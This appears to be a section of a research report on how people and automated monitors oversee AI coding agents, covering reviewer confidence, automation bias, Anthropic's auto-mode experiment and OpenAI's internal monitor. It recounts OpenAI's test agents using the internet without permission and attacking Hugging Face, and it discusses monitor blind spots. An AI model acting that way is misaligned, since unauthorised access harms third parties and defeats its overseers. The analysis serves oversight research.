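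Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling who had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 missed cases, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when people fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Seeing their mistakes did not make people significantly less confident in the second round.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks but not for comparing different people. A manager might therefore learn more by asking a reviewer, "Did you check this as carefully as you usually do?" than by asking whether they are sure.

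More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed about 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. This fits the idea that knowing the work matters more than knowing the model, but it isn't a fair test. The researchers had planted the defects, so someone who had learned how a real agent tends to fail had little chance to use that knowledge. The groups of beginners and advanced programmers were also very small.

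The supplied tests acted as a simple automated monitor, and Dissanayake and colleagues designed the silent defects to pass them, so everything participants caught was something the tests had missed. People can therefore add to a weak monitor, but a better set of tests, or a second AI model reading the code, might have found the same defects. The 39% also leaves out false alarms, such as time spent hunting for faults in correct code.

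### How developers choose what to check

The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in their June 2026 study were far more experienced than most of these participants, and 13 of them had been programming for at least seven years. They still did not try to check everything, and the study describes their aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight.

Skipping extra checks can be reasonable. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs contain a silent defect, and five extra minutes of checking per run would catch half of them. A developer who checked 100 runs would spend 500 minutes to catch two or three defects, or about 200 minutes for each. That is not worthwhile for a throwaway script, but it is well worth the time for a payment system. The developer has to recognise which kind of work they are looking at and avoid checks that cannot reveal the problem. Some of the developers accepted any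 code that passed its tests, a shortcut that would have caught none of the 71 silent defects.

Some of the developers' oversight happened before the agent acted, while they were setting limits or planning the work with it. An experienced developer who reads a plan and says it will break the login page is anticipating a failure just as much as one who stops the agent halfway through.

Figures from Claude Code suggest that people pay more attention at the planning stage. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out a particular action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of the rejected plans were probably sound, and the user just didn't like them. But a plan is short and comes up once, while permission requests can come up hundreds of times a day.

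### Automation bias and the decline of vigilance

Two well-known weaknesses make routine supervision difficult. People tend to accept what an automated system produces instead of looking for other evidence (**automation bias**), and they notice less the longer they watch for something rare (**decline of vigilance**). The two often occur together, because each time the system succeeds, people have more reason to trust it and less reason to keep looking.

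Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The experiment gives some evidence that this kind of alertness fades fast. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the second figure comes from six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one, so the effect needs replication.

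Anthropic ran a much larger test while deciding whether to replace Claude Code's permission requests with an automated check called auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The researchers recorded whether the tester approved it and gave the same commands to auto mode.

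The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed are enough to fill in the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them (about 5%). If the testers' catches had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

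Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change. Part of the drop may be because people who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests, but we would also expect a drop if approval had become a habit.

This is strong evidence against relying on people to approve commands one at a time, but weaker evidence about experts. The testers were not working on their own projects, had nothing to lose if a command did damage, and were focused on a coding task rather than looking for danger. An engineer who knows which database holds the customer records might react to a command that means nothing to a hired tester. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

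The test also reports no false alarm rate for auto mode. A check that blocked 89% of safe and dangerous commands alike would have scored just as well. Auto mode must be more selective than that, because at the payroll company Gusto only about 10% of sessions included any blocked action. But a full comparison would need to count the safe commands that each side refused.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data add little to the experiment's evidence, because a model graded the sessions and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

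Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, so many users who would once have approved actions themselves or let everything through now have an automated check instead. The February figures on interruptions predate this change. Experienced people may now notice more, because they no longer spend their attention on routine requests, or less, because they trust the check.

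### Employees' reports and OpenAI's monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI compared what its own employees reported with what an AI monitor flagged. The monitor covered 99.9% of the work that coding agents did internally, and the company sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. A commenter discussing the announcement, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, noted OpenAI's statement that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as problems they had not reported.

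On its face, this means employees added nothing to the monitor. The same commenter objected that employees' reports are "a pretty low bar". The commenter was mainly concerned with whether the monitor would work against deliberate evasion, but the objection also applies to ordinary mistakes.

A problem gets reported only if an employee notices it, thinks it matters and takes the trouble to report it. Many who see an agent do something odd will undo the change and start again. On the Dutch surgical wards, nurses called a doctor about only one in ten of their worries over patients with normal vital signs. If programmers are similar, their reports leave out most of what they noticed, and probably the subtler part, since people are more likely to report blatant misbehaviour, which a monitor is also more likely to catch.

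A monitor can also have a perfect record on a small number of reports and still miss many problems. If employees had made ten reports, for example, a monitor that caught only 74% of such problems would flag all ten about one time in 20. Problems that neither the employees nor the monitor noticed appear in neither count.

OpenAI's finding shows that a monitor can cover far more of the agents' work than voluntary reports can. Employees see only their own agents' work, and not all of it. To learn whether experienced programmers notice things the monitor doesn't, OpenAI would have to give both the same random sample of runs, ask the programmers to record every suspicion, and have other people establish later what had gone wrong.

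### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

People and tools also picked up signs of trouble before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's 26 August report on the incident shows who or what picked up each sign.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission | Testing went on |
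| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the agents and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised another alert, a day after heavy agent activity had put an internal service out of action | The main attack began on 8 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer |
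| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* puts the internal team's observation about a month before the June alert, so people noticed first. Early human noticing like this might justify keeping experts on watch, but it added no value here because it did not lead anyone to stop the testing.

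The tool's June alert reached people who could act. The on-call staff worked out that agents were behind the activity and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the activity and at least partly understood it, but did not foresee where it would lead.

By July, the monitoring was also failing to provide the information people most needed. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later. So the tools failed as well as the people. But the first two warnings came early enough, and neither changed the outcome.

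The on-call staff are easy to judge too harshly. They had probably never seen agents in a test go on to attack another company, so they had no pattern to recognise. Ajeya Cotra had also found a harmless explanation for one of the early signs. Published accounts of the incident don't give the number of other alerts the staff had investigated and rightly dismissed that summer. If there were hundreds, letting the evaluation continue may have seemed normal.

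OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is a stronger claim. If staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, 11 days before the main attack began, but restarted it without understanding the problem, they might only have delayed the attack.

The decision to continue is harder to defend when we compare the harm each mistake could do. Suppose an attack on another company would do 100 times as much harm as a needless pause in testing. Pausing is then the better choice whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. To justify a pause, the staff didn't have to believe that an attack was likely, only that they couldn't safely rule it out. The fire captain who pulled his crew out of the burning house faced a similar choice.

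A pause may have seemed harder to justify inside OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had e-mailed top executives months earlier to warn that security around the models was inadequate. Executives told them that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees had warned about security in general rather than forecast this attack, and we don't know whether the same pressure influenced the on-call staff in June. But the exchange does show that experts' concerns had reached people with the authority to act, who put the release date first.

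Another expert observer would probably have added little in this case, because the company already had several warnings it did not act on. A rule for responding to warnings might have helped more. Some hospitals let a nurse call the rapid response team on worry alone. Similarly, an AI company could let any member of a testing team pause an evaluation when an agent crosses a boundary, and require someone outside the team to explain what happened before the evaluation restarts. This would cause some needless pauses, and staff might come to approve restarts as automatically as Claude Code's users approve commands. The company could check for that by recording how often a restart led to trouble.
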